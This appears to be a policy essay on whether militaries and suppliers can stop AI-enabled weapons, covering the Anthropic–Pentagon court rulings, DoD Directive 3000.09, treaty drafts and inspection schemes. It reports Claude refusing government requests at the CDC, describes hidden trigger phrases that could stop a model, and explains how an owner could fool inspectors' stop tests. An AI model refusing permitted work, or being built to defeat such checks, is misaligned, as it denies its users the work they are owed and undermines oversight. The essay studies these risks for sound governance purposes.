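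Two Anthropic executives replied in sworn statements that the company has no means to access, change or shut down a model after handing it over, and can't see what the military asks Claude to do. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model instead, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it for use.

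The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each request. The monitor cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Once Claude runs on a military network that Anthropic can't reach, the company has no way to order it to stop, just as a navy can't send orders to a boat that is out of contact. Claude Gov also needs no renewals from the company, so it would keep running. The network's isolation keeps out the supplier as well as enemies. The military can still shut the model down because it controls the computers.

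The Pentagon offered no evidence to contradict the sworn statements. The California court treated this as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation was unfounded.

Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage terms. A rule requiring such a call would still fail in some of the emergencies the exception was meant for, because a commander whose communications were jammed could not make the call.

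### The August ruling

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the narrower of the two laws. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions into it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that the law was aimed at hidden acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term was not one. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

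By then the Pentagon had fallen back on a different technical argument. It said that because AI models are opaque, the supplier could make hard-to-detect changes to a future version of Claude that introduced vulnerabilities. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model in the situations where it plans to use it, and decides for itself when to install a new one. The Pentagon had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. That left its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that the distrust was genuine, partly because on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new contract language and told him they were "very close".

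The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep Claude, but a buyer may need months to replace a supplier, even one it calls a threat. Hegseth had allowed up to six months to replace Claude and expected Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime. MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through the change.

### The September ruling

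On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2 to 1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which has broader wording. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

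Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. He also considered manipulation a certainty, not just a risk, because the company does it openly.

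According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority's argument did not depend on a live switch. Katsas also noted that Claude's restrictions had already prevented it from doing tasks that government users requested. The California record describes such refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

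The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had raised questions about that use with a software vendor. In the California case, no one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. In the appeals court's view, the episode still left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as expected.

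Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive or subversive interference. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Her concern about the breadth of the ruling is reasonable. National Law Review suggests that the ruling could now cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. Almost every supplier of modern software can do at least one of these.

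Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude.

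### Training, updates and switches

In the California case, it was undisputed that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court said Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. These accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic can train a new model to refuse a whole class of tasks before delivering it, but can't access a delivered copy to stop a particular mission.

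A supplier has several ways to limit what a buyer does, and each calls for a different precaution.

| Supplier's means of control | When it takes effect | Does the supplier need a link to the machine? | Buyer's main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | Immediately | Yes | Cut the link |
| Expiring permit | When it lapses | Only to renew it | Hold a renewal key |
| Withheld updates or spares | Over months or years | No | Stockpile, or make its own |
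| Trained refusal | Whenever the task comes up | No | Test before installing |
| Contract term | When a court enforces it | No | Refuse to sign |

Isolating a system from its supplier blocks stop orders, but it makes an expiring permit more dangerous because it also blocks renewals. It has no effect on a trained refusal, which is part of the model. A refusal that testing missed could first appear in combat, when the isolation would prevent even a willing supplier from helping.

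Updates give both the manufacturer and the navy some power. The patrol boat could require two signatures on new software, one from the manufacturer to prove where it came from and one from the navy after testing. The manufacturer could not then change the software without the navy's consent, but the navy could not make the manufacturer write the next update. Similarly, if the Pentagon froze a Claude model, the model would keep working as before, but its rivals would improve and the Pentagon would find faults that only Anthropic knew how to correct.

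### Proving that there is no switch

Proving that a fighter or a language model has no off switch is far harder than proving that it has one, which only requires finding the switch. F-35 buyers do not have the aircraft's full source code, so believing an official denial means trusting the supplier. A language model is harder still to check, because even its developer cannot read its billions of numerical settings as a list of rules.

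Testing gives useful evidence about ordinary faults. If a model wrongly refuses 1 in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, at random, a test of 1,000 such requests has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. The buyer would need about 30,000 requests without a refusal to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Such tests give almost no evidence about whether the supplier or an enemy agent has planted a deliberate trigger, such as a secret phrase that makes the model stop.

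The result therefore depends heavily on who has to prove what. Lin asked the Pentagon for evidence that Anthropic could or would sabotage Claude, and it had none. The appeals court judges gave more weight to the uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to the models that would replace Claude, so they are a better reason to keep all such models away from critical functions than to exclude one company's. The majority's stronger point was that Anthropic had announced in advance that there were things it did not want its model to do.

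### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's best argument is that the maker knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An engine manufacturer that knew its engine failed above a certain temperature would also want a temperature limit in the contract. The comparison is weaker for domestic surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but it also argued that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

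The Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic, as the America First Policy Institute puts it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. A commander planning an attack has to know beforehand whether the system will work. The institute adds that officials accountable to the public should decide how the country fights. This is an objection to the supplier's override, not to overrides in general, and the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that can break off an engagement.

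Katsas ended his opinion by describing two dangers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on one, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, which is a false stop. RedState quotes him on the other, unconstrained models "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force". Preventing that may require the kind of refusal that the Pentagon objected to. The court left it to the President and the Secretary to weigh the two dangers.

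The public has an interest in both reliable weapons and limits on their use, but it was not a party to the contract. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) objects that the most consequential limits on the government's use of AI were in one private company's terms. He calls such limits undemocratic in origin and brittle in practice. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, which supports Gantt's claim that the limits are brittle. The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's restrictions by changing suppliers, whereas a law passed by Congress would apply to whichever model it bought.

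## What do present rules require, and can anyone check?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, not a law. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without an operator's help. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, so it would apply to a US Navy patrol boat only if the boat was armed.

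### Deactivation in Directive 3000.09

The directive's passage on the interface between people and machines requires that trained operators have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". A well-labelled button on a console ashore might satisfy this requirement. The directive does not require the button to work while the boat is out of contact, and it sets no maximum delay.

The previous edition, from 2012, had a rule for lost communications. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its link, it was allowed to finish an attack that an operator had approved, but not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition dropped this rule, although its definitions preserve part of the effect. A weapon designed to pick new targets when its link fails counts as autonomous, so it normally needs approval from senior officials.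 Those officials can now approve a design that the old rule prohibited for semi-autonomous weapons.

The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This rule is the closest the directive comes to a time-limited permit. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement, which it can do without receiving a message. But the limit applies to each engagement, not the whole patrol, so the boat could break off one attack and look for another target.

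Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive does not require this of every autonomous weapon, but it gives designers a reason to choose it, because supervised weapons can skip the senior review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or unmanned vessels against equipment, such as incoming drones. A gun that protects the patrol boat could therefore skip the review because an operator supervises it, even though a jammer could cut the operator's link.

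Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Before fielding, the reviewers check the deactivation procedures and ask for evidence that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must plan for. It also says that minimising failure doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. This fairly describes the trade-off between missed and false stops, but leaves each weapons programme to decide how many of each to accept.

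DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a description of the Pentagon's directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". This is true of a supervised weapon with a working link. But the directive doesn't guarantee that a fully autonomous weapon can be stopped remotely when it is out of contact, or require a timer that would stop it without a remote command.

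### The overdue update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. There was no public sign of it by early December, so it is unknown whether the new version exists or what it requires on deactivation.

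A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes new targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without telling the public. According to the doctrine, future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

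The president's memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but it does not mention deactivating weapons. It is more specific about unwanted stops, requiring that no company or adversary be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to disable or degrade it. The Pentagon takes the same position on companies in its dispute with Anthropic.

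The same policy, if applied literally to adversaries, would count against any time-limited permit, because an enemy can make the permit lapse by jamming the renewals. The new directive could avoid this conflict by limiting how long a weapon may operate without contact and treating a stop after that time as correct behaviour.

Congress may set its own requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to include methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. These requirements are stronger than the directive's, but manual control doesn't help an owner who can't reach the machine. The House version mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) reported on November 17 that Congress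 still had to agree on a final bill, whose future was uncertain.

### Other promises to stop

The directive also incorporates the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which requires systems to be "governable". The United States used similar language in its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. The European Union's 2024 AI Act and a draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 deal with stopping AI systems more generally.

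| Text | Provision on stopping | Legal force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Governable" principle | Ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour | Pentagon policy | The Pentagon's AI |
| Political declaration | Safeguards against failure, for example disengaging or deactivating such systems | None | Military AI of the countries that endorse it |
| EU AI Act | A "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state | Law | High-risk systems, but not those used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
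| Microsoft's draft code | Models must accept shutdown | None | Microsoft's own models |

The "governable" principle and the political declaration both concern systems that behave in unintended ways. Suppose the patrol boat attacks the kind of ship the navy told it to attack, but does so an hour after a ceasefire begins. The boat is working as designed, so it isn't clear that either text would require the navy to be able to stop it.

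The EU provision is the most complete of the four because it also covers the state the machine is left in after it stops. But EU lawmakers wrote it for systems such as medical devices and hiring software, whose operators rarely lose contact with them. Even without the military exclusion, it would not settle what a machine should do when no operator can reach it to stop it.

Microsoft's draft deals with whether a model obeys a stop order, which the other texts assume. Even a model that always accepts shutdown must first receive the order. The draft would also have a model fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and a revised version is due to guide the company's models from 2027.

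On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These are still subjects for negotiation, so the compact does not yet set rules for stopping a machine. If it covered machines that work out of contact, people could not reach them at every moment, so "always" keeping control would have to mean deciding beforehand how long a machine may run alone.

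### The Geneva draft

The landmine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already sets deadlines and failure rates for self-destruction, and the convention may eventually cover autonomous weapons too. On November 21, 2026, its member states agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

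The instrument could still become binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group of governmental experts (GGE) working on it may recommend a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate treaty negotiations, which 163 states had urged at the UN the month before.

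The CCW GGE LAWS rolling text, the expert group's working draft as it stood on December 18, 2025, would have states ensure that someone can deactivate lethal autonomous weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

Under the draft's "and/or" wording, a state could comply by fitting only a radio stop that any jammer can block. It could also comply with only a self-destruct timer, and then nobody could call the weapon off before the timer ran out. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both. The draft also gives no figure for "timely".

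Another clause in the draft would limit how long and where a weapon operates, and how many engagements it undertakes by itself. Combining the time limit with self-deactivation would amount to a time-limited permit. The weapon should be unable to extend that permit, because a further clause would bar it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

This wording may have changed since. The group's final report contains "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Before the group's last session, which ended on September 4, ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the elements already in the draft report. Some states want to interpret these elements narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's view is that references to control do not require constant direct human control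 of a weapon, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

### Checks inside the Pentagon

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon follows its own directive. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so they cannot learn which weapons passed or how well the deactivation procedures worked in tests.

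Congress's audit agency, the GAO, has more access. In October 2026 it published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how many weapons lack a working stop.

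The Pentagon also has few people to do the checking. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its main weapons-testing office by two-thirds. Under the directive, that office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons.

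### When the owner is the one to be checked

An authenticated timer protects an owner who wants the stop to work, but a treaty inspector can't assume the owner wants that. The navy that owns the patrol boat controls its hardware, software and keys, and may prefer a boat that never stops when its signals are jammed.

If the override is only software, the navy can remove it after the inspectors leave. A single setting may determine whether a weapon is permitted or prohibited. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but their operators still approve each attack.

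Inspectors can't ask for the signing key either, because anyone who holds it can command the fleet. They could watch a boat halt when the navy sends a signed stop order, but this would prove only that one boat stopped once. Suppose the navy has 100 boats and has disabled the override on ten. If inspectors tested one boat at random, they would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the deception. They would have to test 25 boats to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten.

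### Glass boxes

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check compliance with a treaty that would ban autonomous attacks but allow remotely controlled ones. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, so instead of software inspections they wanted proof after each attack that a person had ordered it.

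1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each identify themselves with a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of this record and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
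3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the contents of both boxes. A spy who stole their database would learn nothing useful from the hashes.
5. If someone alleges an illegal attack, the state produces its record. The inspectors compare it with the hash to see whether the state has altered it, and check that the command came before the shot.

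The scheme is a good way to protect military secrets while making it hard to alter records later. However, a hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it, so a state could stage the video and seal a false record. The scheme also misses any weapon the state has not registered, although Gubrud and Altmann argue that the large-scale testing such weapons need would be hard to hide.

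The scheme works less well for weapons out of contact, because the console's message reaches the weapon's box only if the link works. If jamming starts just after a pilot approves a target, the drone may strike with no matching entry in its box, just as an illegal autonomous weapon would. Investigators would then have to rely on the console's record alone.

The glass boxes verify that a person ordered an attack, but the method could be adapted to verify that a person could have stopped it. A box connected to the patrol boat's timer and engine relay could record each permit renewal, each expiry and the moment the engine lost power. The navy would keep the log and give inspectors only the hashes. After an incident, the navy could use the log to show whether the boat had been running on an expired permit. Gubrud and Altmann called their scheme a conceptual sketch, and this version would need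 as much development.

### What inspectors could test

**Expiry under jamming** is the easiest stop to verify. Inspectors pick a boat, the navy renews its permit, and the inspectors then block every signal and wait to see whether the boat stops. The navy doesn't have to reveal a key, because the inspectors only block signals. But the test shows roughly how long the boat can run without contact, and an enemy could use that to decide how long to jam it. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting only a maximum permit length, such as seven days, and letting the navy use shorter permits that vary from patrol to patrol.

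The inspectors should also broadcast false time signals to check that they cannot postpone the expiry. A dishonest navy could program the boat to recognise a test and stop only then, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. Unannounced tests at sea would make this harder.

A shutdown timer that is physically separate from the main computer takes longer to disable than a software setting. Inspectors can trace the wires from the timer to the engine's fuel valve and the weapons' firing circuit, switch off the main computer, and confirm that the timer still cuts both. They can then seal the timer so that any later tampering shows. A navy preparing for war could still break the seals and bypass the timers. If each boat took one technician two hours, ten technicians would need 20 hours to bypass the timers on 100 boats, and they could not do this to boats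 at sea, whereas a software change could reach the whole fleet in minutes.

**Recovery from seeded compromise** is a test for the owner's engineers to run, because it exposes the boat's firmware. One team installs hostile firmware that ignores stop orders and sends false confirmations. Another team, which does not know how the hostile firmware works, has to regain control within the promised time while a jammer blocks the link for part of that period. The Pentagon could add this test without a new rule, since the directive already requires cyber testing and proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly.

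Repeating such tests measures reliability, but demonstrating high reliability takes many trials. American ranges require flight termination systems to have a reliability of 0.999, with 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate that by testing alone, a navy would need 2,995 consecutive successful stops. It could run that many trials on the timer and relay in a laboratory, but not on whole boats at sea. The result would also apply only to the kinds of failure and attack that the engineers had thought to include.
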